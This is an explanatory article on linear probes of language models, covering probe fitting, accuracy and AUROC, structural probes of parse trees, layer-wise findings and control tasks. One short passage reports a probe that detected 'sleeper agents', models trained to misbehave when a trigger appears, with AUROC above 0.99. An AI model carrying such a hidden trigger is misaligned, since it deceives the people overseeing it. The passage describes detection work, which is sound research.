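# Linear probes of language models: what they show about meaning in hidden states and what they leave unexplained

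## What is a linear probe, and what does its score measure?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to find out whether some property of a neural network's input, such as the part of speech of a word or the truth of a sentence, is easy to predict from the numbers the network computes partway through processing it. Training changes only the probe. Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they applied it to image classifiers. Language researchers were already using similar methods, which Belinkov's critical review, *Probing Classifiers*, traces to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors.

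Researchers use linear probes because nobody can tell what a language model's internal numbers stand for just by looking at them. Engineers choose how the model learns, but they do not choose what any of those numbers will represent.

### The vector that a probe reads

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. Each layer has an attention part, which brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each vector separately.

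Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the result after layer ℓ as a running sum (they leave out a rescaling step):

h_ℓ = h_0 + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the vector the token started with. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. A ten-token sentence produces 320 hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B, not counting the starting vectors, and a probe usually uses one of them.

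### The procedure

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) followed the usual steps in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They started with 1,594 labelled statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", half true and half false. They ran each statement through a frozen model, one whose weights no longer change, and stored a hidden state.

Choosing which hidden state to store takes some judgement. Poulis and colleagues used the one at the last token, the full stop. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that only the last position has access to the whole input, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Some researchers instead average the hidden states of all the tokens, which also gives a single vector but blurs information present at only one position. Even the choice between neighbouring tokens can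 matter. When Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, read the final word of a statement instead of the full stop after it, the largest differences between hidden states sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

Researchers have no agreed rule for choosing which layer to probe. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at each layer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues picked the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer. They chose it because they found that probes from middle layers generalized to new conditions better than probes from late layers.

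Next comes the fitting. The standard probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a single number. The term w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the products. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as the probability that the label is "true". The probability passes one half exactly where w·h + b passes zero. Geometrically, the probe cuts the space of hidden states in two with a flat surface, a hyperplane, and w is the direction at right angles to it. For Llama-3.1-8B, all that such a probe can learn fits into 4,097 numbers. (Poulis and colleagues managed with 4,096: they subtracted the average hidden state first and dropped b.)

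They fitted w on 1,116 of the statements and kept the other 478 for the test.

### Three ways of choosing w

Logistic regression, the most common choice, fits w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The loss it minimises is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. If some hyperplane separates the two classes without error, the direction of w approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between them, while the length of w keeps growing. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, which stops the growth.

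Difference of means needs no search at all. It averages the hidden states of the positive class, averages those of the negative class and subtracts:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

That gives a direction but no cut-off. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) puts the cut-off halfway between the two projected means, while *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) keeps w and fits only b by logistic regression.

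Linear discriminant analysis starts from the same difference and corrects it:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how the entries of the hidden state vary together within each class. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions in which examples vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. The method assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and that both clouds have the same shape (*CausalGym*, 2024). If the clouds are perfectly round, the method gives the same direction as difference of means.

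Suppose hidden states had only two entries, and a researcher had six of them:

| Hidden state | Class | First entry | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1) | positive | 3 | 2 |
| (4,2) | positive | 4 | 2 |
| (5,3) | positive | 5 | 2 |
| (1,1) | negative | 1 | 0 |
| (2,2) | negative | 2 | 0 |
| (3,3) | negative | 3 | 0 |

The positive mean is (4,2) and the negative mean is (2,2), so the difference of means is (2,0). Scores along that direction depend only on the first entry, which is 3 for both the lowest positive and the highest negative, so no cut-off separates the classes. The direction (1,−1) gives every positive a score of 2 and every negative a score of 0, so any cut-off in between sorts all six correctly. The second entry helps here even though it takes the values 1, 2 and 3 in both classes and predicts nothing by itself.

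Linear discriminant analysis finds this direction, (1,−1). Within each class the points lie along a slanted line, so all the variation irrelevant to the label runs in the direction (1,1), and the correction almost entirely removes it. Σ has no inverse here, because the points have no spread across the line. The usual fix is to add a tiny number to its diagonal. With the 10⁻⁶ that *How Language Models Choose Sides* uses, the formula gives a million times (1,−1) plus a negligible remainder. Logistic regression without a penalty also approaches (1,−1), since that direction leaves the widest gap between the classes. Difference of means misses it because, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes, it uses only the class centres, while logistic regression uses every training example.

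On real hidden states, the methods often perform similarly, and the more sophisticated one does not always do better. Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, in contexts where they had trained the model to answer wrongly. They scored each probe by how much of the performance gap between a weak reference probe and a strong one it closed. On average, logistic regression closed 68% of the gap, difference of means 69% and linear discriminant analysis 60%. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports little difference between logistic regression and difference of means on medical questions, except in one style of text, where difference of means did better on all four models. Difference of means may hold up well because it ignores the finer structure of its training data and so has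 less to overfit.

### Accuracy, AUROC and R²

Accuracy is the share of examples the probe labels correctly. It depends on the cut-off and should be compared with a baseline, because a rule that always answers "positive" is 90% accurate when 90% of the texts are positive.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly drawn positive example scores above a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half. The six points make nine such pairs. Scoring by the first entry alone puts eight pairs in the right order and ties one, so the AUROC is 8.5/9, or about 0.94. Scoring with (1,−1) gives an AUROC of 1. Guessing would give 0.5, and a value of 0 means that the probe separates the classes perfectly but in reverse order. Using a probe in practice still requires a cut-off, and Mallen and colleagues note that the right one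 depends on how bad false alarms are compared with misses.

Some properties are quantities, such as the year of an event. The probe then drops σ and predicts w·h + b directly, and the usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

If the true values are 10, 20 and 30 and the probe predicts 12, 20 and 28, the squared errors add up to 8. The squared distances of the true values from their mean add up to 200, so R² is 1 − 8/200 = 0.96. Always predicting the mean gives an R² of 0, and a bad probe can score below 0 on new data.

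All of these scores mean very little on the examples used to fit the probe. A straight line can divide three points in a plane under any labelling, unless the points lie in a row. Similarly, a hyperplane in 4,096 dimensions can divide up to 4,097 points under any labelling, barring such coincidences. Poulis and colleagues had 1,116 training statements, so some probe would have separated them without error even if a coin toss had decided which were labelled true. That probe would have scored at chance on the 478 held-out statements, so only the held-out score counts. Alain and Bengio warn that when a probe merely overfits, its measurements are "entirely meaningless".

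The split between training and test data also has to be fair. The medical study held out a fifth of its facts across every style of text, so that the test contained no reworded copies of training facts. Even then, "new" test examples may differ only slightly from the training examples, such as by naming a different city in the same sentence.

### Why keep the probe linear?

A more powerful probe would often score higher. The trouble is that its success would reveal less about the model.

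A model might store two yes-or-no facts as two separate entries, giving the hidden states (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). A researcher wants to know whether the model represents that the two facts agree. No straight line puts (0,0) and (1,1) on one side and the other two points on the other, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four right. A small neural network gets all four right, but it does so by comparing the two entries itself. Barez and colleagues distinguish between what can be computed from a representation and what the representation encodes.

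Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observe that if a representation loses no information about the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it, so a high score may reflect the probe's own learning. In their part-of-speech experiments, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy and a non-linear one 97.3%, though the non-linear probe was far better at memorising labels that Hewitt and Liang had assigned at random.

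A linear probe is useful because it measures whether information is in a form that a linear classifier can use. Belinkov reports the view of Pimentel and colleagues that anyone who wants to estimate how much information a model holds about a property should use the most complex probe available, since a weak probe will miss some of it. They are right about estimating the amount of information, but processing cannot add any. Taken as a whole, a later layer holds no more information about the input than an earlier one, and none holds more than the input itself. By that measure, no layer would be a better place to look for a property than the raw text. Processing can, however, change the form of the information. When Alain and Bengio placed linear probes along ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error on new images fell almost without interruption, from 94% after the first block of layers to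 31% after the last, because the information was in a form the later probes could use better.

The restriction also fits how transformers work. Each attention head and each MLP begins by multiplying the rescaled hidden state by a matrix, which computes many weighted sums of its entries. A linear probe computes one such sum, so whatever it can pick out is available to the next layer in a single step.

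Because the probe is linear, a low score proves little. The property may be absent from the hidden states, or they may encode it in a form that no single hyperplane can separate.

### Four claims that a score may be taken to support

Suppose a probe classifies film reviews as favourable or hostile, and gets 95% of the held-out reviews right. That score directly supports only the claim that sentiment is linearly readable from the hidden state, for reviews of the kind tested and at the layer and token that the probe read. People may also take it to mean that the model computed the sentiment, that the model uses it, or that we now know what the direction w stands for, but the score does not directly support these claims.

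Sometimes the first claim is enough. Barez and colleagues describe a difference-of-means probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built to detect "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. A probe like this can work as an alarm whether or not the model uses the direction.

A probe's success at predicting a review's sentiment does not prove that the model computed it. The review may contain the word "dreadful", and the probe may be able to predict the sentiment from that word's vector before the first layer processes it. Even when the layers improve the probe's score, the improvement may not come from training. When Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before training it, its random layers reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

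The score also does not show that the model uses sentiment to choose its next word. The probe is trained after the model and finds a correlation between hidden states and labels, but later layers may ignore the direction it finds. Belinkov calls this disconnect between probe and model a main limitation of the method. Testing whether the model uses the direction requires changing the hidden state and observing the output. A high score is also not very surprising when the model's behaviour already differs between the two classes. *How Language Models Choose Sides*, which probes how models settle conflicts between instructions, calls an accurate direction "the prior expectation, not a surprise", because a model that produces both outcomes must encode the distinction somewhere.

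The fourth claim is the easiest to make without noticing, because the researcher has already named the direction "sentiment" after the labels. If the favourable reviews in the sample also happened to be longer, a direction that tracked length would score well on the held-out reviews too, and the researcher couldn't tell from the 95% score.

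## What did early probes find, and did they recover syntax?

Most of the first probes of language models looked for grammar. A probe needs labelled examples, and linguists had already labelled large collections of text with parts of speech, tenses and sentence structure. Belinkov considers this reliance on labelled data a limitation, because researchers can only test for properties that somebody has already labelled, often only in English.

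### Word vectors and sentence vectors

In 2015, before transformers existed, many language programs started from word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Software such as word2vec learns these vectors from which words tend to occur near each other, without any grammatical labels. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers on them to predict features such as part of speech, case, gender and tense in several languages. The embedding methods he compared behaved similarly, though the one trained on parsed sentences did best. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Vectors Encode Referential Attributes*, predicted facts about countries and cities, such as population, from the vectors of their names, with 30% less error than a simple baseline.

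A fixed vector can only record what is typical of a word. "Run" has the same vector in "a long run" and in "they run", so a classifier that reads this vector must give the same answer both times. To test whether a network represents the grammar of a particular sentence, researchers had to probe vectors that the network computed from the whole sentence.

In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) probed a translation system for syntax. One network in the system reads an English sentence word by word and compresses it into a vector, and a second network writes the French translation from that vector. A logistic regression probe on the vector could tell active sentences from passive ones with about 93% accuracy, compared with about 83% for always answering "active". When they repeated the test on a network trained to reproduce the English sentence instead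 of translating it, the probe did no better than always answering "active".

Both networks read the same English sentences, so the wording alone cannot explain why the probe succeeded only on the translation network. A single probe score could not have ruled that out. The copying network probably had the information too, since a decoder could not rebuild a sentence from a vector that did not distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the dog was bitten by the man". Learning to translate seems to have put that distinction into a form that a linear classifier could read.

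In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) asked whether sentence vectors record the number of words in a sentence, which words they are and their order. They trained classifiers on 150,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested them on 25,000 others. They compared two kinds of sentence vector. One came from an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, trained to reproduce sentences. The other was the average of the word2vec vectors of the sentence's words.

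For length, the classifier had to put each sentence into one of eight bands. Always choosing the most common band would have been right 20% of the time. The classifier was right 82% to 87% of the time with LSTM vectors that had enough dimensions, and 45% to 65% with the averages. Adi and colleagues had not expected an average to reflect how many words went into it. When they replaced every word with a random one, the score barely fell, so the classifier was not relying on words typical of long sentences.

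The explanation turned out to be statistical. If the word vectors behave like independent random draws centred on zero, and σ² is the expected squared length of one of them, then the average of n of them has an expected squared length of

σ²/n

The average of twenty word vectors has about half the norm of an average of five. A classifier could use this difference to recover sentence length, although nobody designed the average to record length and no network computed it.

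The word-order results were also surprising. The classifier received the sentence vector and the vectors of two words, and had to decide which word came first. It was 91% accurate with sentence vectors from the largest LSTM and 70% accurate with averaged word vectors, even though averaging discards word order. Adi and colleagues suggest that some words tend to come before others, which would let the classifier partly predict the order from the two word vectors alone. On the third test, which asked whether a given word was in the sentence, averages with 100 or 300 dimensions beat the LSTM by a wide margin.

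The tests for word order and word content require the classifier to compare the sentence vector with the word vectors. A linear probe cannot do this, for the same reason that it cannot detect whether two yes-or-no entries match, so these tests do not really measure linear readability.

In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) turned this approach into a standard set of ten tests, which they ran on three kinds of encoder trained in eight ways. Two tests concern the surface of the sentence: its length, and which of 1,000 target words it contains. Three concern syntax: how deep the parse tree is, which phrases make up the top level of the sentence, and whether two neighbouring words have swapped places. The other five concern the tense of the main verb, the number (singular or plural) of its subject, the number of its object, whether an odd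 noun or verb has replaced the original, and whether two clauses have swapped places.

As a baseline, plain averages of word vectors scored about 89% on tense, presumably because a word like "was" often reveals the tense. On swapped neighbours they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, because swapping two words leaves the average unchanged. An encoder can therefore score well on tense without representing sentence structure, but it needs at least some sensitivity to order to score well on swapped words. Belinkov reports that Conneau and colleagues got higher scores from more complex classifiers, but that the comparisons between encoders were much the same.

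### Reading a parse tree from hidden states

In all of these tests, the probe predicts one label at a time. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tried to recover a sentence's whole parse tree at once.

They probed two models that had recently improved results on a wide range of language tasks. ELMo is a recurrent network from the Allen Institute for AI. BERT, from Google, is a transformer trained to predict missing words. It comes in a 12-layer version, BERT-base, and a 24-layer version, BERT-large. Unlike in Llama, each token's hidden state in BERT can draw on the words after it as well as the words before it, and so can reflect the whole sentence.

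A dependency parse links each word to the word it depends on, except for the root, which is usually the main verb. Take "The dog that bit me barked". The root is "barked", and "dog" is its subject. "The" depends on "dog", and so does "bit", because the clause "that bit me" describes the dog. Finally, "that" and "me" depend on "bit". Six words need five links. Counting the links between each pair of words gives the following distances:

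| | The | dog | that | bit | me | barked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| that | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| bit | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| me | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| barked | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

"Me" and "barked" are next to each other in the sentence but three links apart in the tree, while "dog" and "barked" are directly linked even though three words separate them. The table determines the tree, because two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1.

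The structural probe predicts this table from hidden states. It consists of a single matrix B, and its estimate of the distance between words i and j is

d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Each row of B is a list of weights, like w in an ordinary linear probe, and gives one weighted sum for each word. The probe squares the difference between the two words' values for each sum, then adds up the squares. Hewitt and Manning trained B on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, which linguists had parsed by hand. Training adjusts a single B, used for every sentence, to minimize the average gap between d(i, j) and the true number of links.

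The square in the formula may look odd, but ordinary distances could not reproduce the table. "The", "bit" and "barked" are each one link from "dog" and two links from each other. For ordinary distances to match, "dog" would have to lie exactly halfway between every two of those three words, which is impossible. Squared distances can match any tree. Give each link its own coordinate, and give each word a 1 for every link on its path from the root:

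| Word | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| barked | (0,0,0,0,0) |
| dog | (1,0,0,0,0) |
| The | (1,1,0,0,0) |
| bit | (1,0,1,0,0) |
| that | (1,0,1,1,0) |
| me | (1,0,1,0,1) |

"The" and "me" differ in three coordinates, so their squared distance is 3, as in the first table. The squared distances for all the other pairs match the table too. If the hidden states contained something like these coordinates, even mixed in with thousands of other numbers, a suitable B could pick them out.

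The last step turns estimated distances into a tree. An algorithm links the closest pair of words, then the next closest, skipping any link that would close a loop, until it has connected every word. Suppose the probe gave 0.8 for "bit" and "me", 0.9 for "The" and "dog", 1.1 for "that" and "bit", 1.2 for "dog" and "bit", 1.5 for "dog" and "that", 1.6 for "dog" and "barked", and more than 2 for every other pair. The algorithm would accept the first four links and skip "dog" and "that", which are already connected through "bit". It would then link "dog" to "barked", and all five links would be correct. If the probe had instead given 1.4 for "me" and "barked", the algorithm would have linked them and stopped before reaching "dog" and "barked". Four of the five links would be correct, a score of 80%.

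Distances don't say which end of a link is the head, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe of the same kind in which ‖Bh_i‖² estimates how many links separate a word from the root. The word with the smallest estimate is the predicted root. They obtained these scores on held-out sentences:

| What the tree is built from | Correct links | Correct root |
|---|---|---|
| Linking each word to its neighbour | 48.9% | 2.9% |
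| ELMo's word vectors before any context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| The same vectors after a random, untrained recurrent network | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

Linking each word to the next is a strong baseline because many English words depend on a neighbouring word. In the example, this would get three of the five links right. Vectors without context do much worse, partly because every occurrence of a word has the same vector. If a sentence contains "the" twice, the probe puts the two at distance zero and the algorithm links them to each other.

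ELMo's layer 1 beats the context-free vectors by 50 points but the untrained network by only 17, and the 17 points are a fairer estimate of what ELMo's training contributed. Even so, a single matrix could recover about four in five parse-tree links from ELMo and BERT, which had learned from raw text alone. Dedicated parsers of the time, which were trained on parse trees, attached more than 95% of words correctly.

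Hidden states in BERT-large have 1,024 entries, but Hewitt and Manning found no further gain from giving the matrix B more than 64 or 128 rows. Even at that size, B has far more adjustable weights than an ordinary linear probe, which has a single list of them.

### Which layers hold the grammar?

Probes recovered parse trees best from layers a little past the middle of BERT. By contrast, in the image classifiers that Alain and Bengio studied in 2016, probes kept improving all the way to the last layer.

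Alain and Bengio illustrate how probes can improve with depth although no layer adds information by showing a photograph of a lion twice, once as a picture and once as the raw data of the image file. The raw data contains at least as much information, but nobody looking at it would see the lion. They found the steady improvement surprising because training directly pushes only the last layer to make the categories linearly separable, and separability in the earlier layers arises as a by-product.

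In their experiments, though, the probes predicted the same categories that the network was trained to predict. BERT is trained to predict masked words, not parse trees. Such a network may well make syntax easy to decode at the depth where it helps most and use later layers to choose the word, so there is no reason to expect a syntax probe to do best at the last layer.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked whether different kinds of linguistic information become available at different layers of BERT. The pipeline in the title is the sequence of programs used in older language software. One program tagged parts of speech, another used those tags to parse the sentence, and later programs identified names, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and coreference (which expressions referred to the same thing).

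They used edge probing, in which a classifier receives the vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicts a label, such as a word's part of speech or whether two phrases refer to the same person. The classifier never sees the rest of the sentence, so any information it uses about the rest has to come from the vectors. Because the classifier was a small neural network rather than a linear probe, the results show what information is easy to extract, but only loosely indicate what a linear probe could read.

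To locate a task in the network, Tenney and colleagues trained one classifier on the input vectors alone, another on the input vectors and layer 1, another that also had layer 2, and so on up to the top. If Δ_ℓ is the improvement in the score when layer ℓ becomes available, the expected layer is

(1·Δ₁ + 2·Δ₂ + … + L·Δ_L) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_L)

where L is the number of layers. Suppose layer 1 adds 6 points, layer 2 adds 3, layer 10 adds 1 and the others add nothing. The expected layer is (6 + 6 + 10)/10 = 2.2. In BERT-large it came to between 3 and 4 for parts of speech and between 9 and 10 for coreference, and Tenney and colleagues report that the tasks appeared in the order of the old pipeline: parts of speech, parsing, names, semantic roles, coreference.

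They also trained classifiers that learned how much weight to give each layer. By this measure the tasks were much closer together, with average layers between about 11 and 16. Equal weights would give an average of 12. The order of the tasks is therefore clearer from where the scores improve than from the weights a classifier learns when it can use all the layers.

The order is also only an average, and individual sentences could depart from it. In one example, a baseball player "smoked toronto in the playoffs". Probes at lower layers classified "toronto" as a place. At higher layers, the probes first identified it as the thing being "smoked" and then reclassified it as an organisation, the team. In the old pipeline, the program that identified names finished before the program for semantic roles began, so it could not have gone back to correct its answer.

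The expected layer can't establish that each stage uses the output of the one before, as "pipeline" suggests. The ordering could come partly from differences in how much context the tasks need. Most English words have one usual part of speech, and the classifier already scored about 88% on that task from the input vectors, whereas coreference may depend on a name several sentences back. A task with more easy cases can have an earlier average layer even if the network handles the hard cases of both tasks at the same depth. To show that BERT uses parts of speech to work out coreference, someone would have to change the part-of-speech information and see whether coreference got worse.

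*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) repeated the analysis with four tasks on a Dutch version of BERT and on Google's multilingual version. Both models roughly followed the earlier order, but the most informative layers came consistently earlier in the multilingual model. A closer look at part-of-speech tagging also made the order look less convincing.

Several years later, Li and Subramani probed 25 models, from BERT-base to Alibaba's much larger Qwen2.5-7B. A 2025 version of their paper, *Echoes of BERT*, reported that the order holds in old and new models, with parts of speech and parsing in early layers, names and semantic roles in the middle, and coreference later. The published version, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2026), focuses on two narrower properties, lexical identity and inflection, in six languages. Lexical identity is which dictionary word a form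 belongs to, so "walks" and "walked" both count as "walk". Inflection is the grammatical form, such as plural or past tense.

Linear probes could read inflection at every layer, but lexical identity was prominent in the early layers and then faded. The fading makes some sense in a model that predicts the next word, since the exact current word matters less as the prediction takes shape. The persistence of inflection doesn't fit the idea that each kind of information has its own place in the network. Li and Subramani also followed both properties through training and found that inflection settled early while the representation of lexical identity kept changing.

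They found that some models compress their middle-layer hidden states into far fewer dimensions. Steering (adding a vector to the hidden state to change the model's behaviour) worked less well at those layers, even though probe accuracy stayed high. The layer where a probe reads a property most accurately is therefore not necessarily the best place to change it.

### How far the early results reach

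By the end of 2019, researchers had good evidence that simple classifiers can read grammatical information from the hidden states of models trained only on raw text, and that this is easier at some layers than others. This was news because a model could conceivably have learned to fill in missing words from co-occurrence statistics without its hidden states reflecting sentence structure. But the evidence came mostly from English and from very few models. *Holmes*, by Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, reviewed 274 probing studies published up to August 2023 and found that researchers had tried 72% of all the tasks on BERT, but had tried the most popular task, part-of-speech tagging, on only 23% of the models.

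Waldis and colleagues later ran linear probes on 59 models with 208 English datasets. The models did better on the structure of words and sentences than on meaning, reasoning or the organisation of longer texts, so the early probes had focused on something models represent comparatively well when they tested grammar. Size helped, but even decoder-only models with 70 billion parameters, which read only from left to right, represented words less stably than BERT-like models with 110 million.

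That gap probably reflects which hidden states were probed as much as what the models have learned. In "The old man the boats", only the words after "man" show that it is a verb. BERT's hidden state for "man" can draw on those words, but a left-to-right model's cannot. Waldis and colleagues also probed only the last layer, which a left-to-right model uses to predict the next word and which may no longer be the best place to find the grammar of the current one.

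Good scores on grammar also depend on which parts of grammar researchers choose to test. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers, covering 1,015 results from probing and other methods. The models captured parts of speech and agreement well, which researchers also test most because they are easy to study. Results were weaker and more variable where syntax affects meaning. One example is binding, the rules that let "himself" refer to John in "John's brother thinks John hurt himself" but not to his brother. Another is the link between a question word and its role in the sentence, as in "What did she say he ate?", where "what" is the object of "ate", five words later.

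## How much of a probe's score comes from the probe or the input text?

Hidden states have so many entries that a linear probe can often sort its training examples perfectly even when the labels are meaningless. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how often this happens. Take N points in d dimensions, with no coincidences such as three points of a plane lying in a row, and label each point positive or negative. Of the 2^N possible labellings, the number that a hyperplane can separate is

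2 · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Four points in a plane have 16 labellings, and the formula gives 2·(1 + 3 + 3) = 14. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that fail are the ones that set one pair of opposite corners against the other. Six points have 64 labellings, and a line can separate exactly half of them.

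The same pattern holds for any number of dimensions d, where a hyperplane can separate half of all labellings of 2(d + 1) points. Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states have 4,096 entries, so a linear probe can fit every labelling of up to 4,097 examples and half of all labellings of 8,194. At 9,000 examples, the share it can fit is below one in a million billion.

Held-out scores avoid this problem, but they still need a baseline. Hewitt and Liang trained their part-of-speech probes on about 950,000 words of newspaper text, far too many for a linear probe to fit an arbitrary label for each one. But most words in a new sentence also occur in the training text, so a probe that has memorised one tag for each common word will tag most of the sentence correctly, whatever else the hidden states contain.

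### Probing a network that has learned nothing

One baseline is the same probe trained on an untrained network. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compares trained recurrent networks with one whose weights were left random. The classifiers, small neural networks rather than linear probes, predicted parts of speech and "supertags", 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. With all the labelled data, about 50,000 sentences, classifiers on the untrained network scored within 3 points of those on the best trained network for parts of speech and within 8 points for supertags.

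A random network's hidden states preserve the input words, even though the network has learned no grammar. The network mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours in a fixed way, and a classifier with enough examples can learn which mixtures go with which tags. To test this explanation, Zhang and Bowman trained classifiers to name a neighbouring word from a hidden state. The classifiers did better with hidden states from the untrained network than with those from any trained network.

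They also cut the classifiers' training data to 1%. The best of the trained networks lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags, while the untrained network fell below a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag.

The 3-point gap therefore hardly showed what the network had learned from training. The gap's size depends on how much data the probe gets, so it is a poor measure of how much grammar the network has learned.

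### Giving the probe random labels

Hewitt and Liang kept the trained network, ELMo, and changed the labels. Their control task gives each word a random part-of-speech label, drawn in proportion to how common the real ones are. The word keeps that label everywhere it occurs, so "cat" might always be labelled a preposition. Because the labels are random, the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

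| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Even the linear probe gets 71.2% of the random tags right. It has 1,024 weights for each of 45 tags, and it doesn't need to memorise the whole vocabulary because a few very common words make up much of any text. Reducing the hidden state to ten numbers makes memorising harder and barely lowers accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to keep probes simple at the time, but it did not reliably make them more selective.

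The results were more worrying for sentence structure. The probe had to identify the word that each word depends on. In the control task, each vocabulary word was randomly assigned to attach always to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on the random rule. A bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words with a single matrix, reached 89.0% and 82.4%. The first probe was more accurate on the real links, but it learned the random rule about equally well. Its extra accuracy may come from information about sentence structure that the hidden states encode non-linearly, but the score alone can't show whether it does.

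Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe's part-of-speech accuracy was 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. The second layer was barely more accurate than the untrained network, but it had the highest selectivity of the three, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on something like part of speech.

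This explanation suggests that a control task doesn't measure the probe alone. If control accuracy changes from layer to layer while the probe stays the same, it must also depend on the hidden states. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the same problem. Its method, which queries the model through a prompt instead of training a separate classifier, reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Judged by that gap, its selectivity, it would be the worst probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.

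Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning and predicts which of them will recover the answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC than their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, a difference that position can't explain.

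### Counting the bits

Zhang and Bowman reduced the probe's training data, and Hewitt and Liang made the probe smaller. Both changes make it harder for a probe to score well without some real regularity in the hidden states. Voita and Titov measure that difficulty directly in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020).

Suppose Alice has a set of hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is close to zero when the probe confidently predicts the correct label. But Bob doesn't start with the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get it to him.

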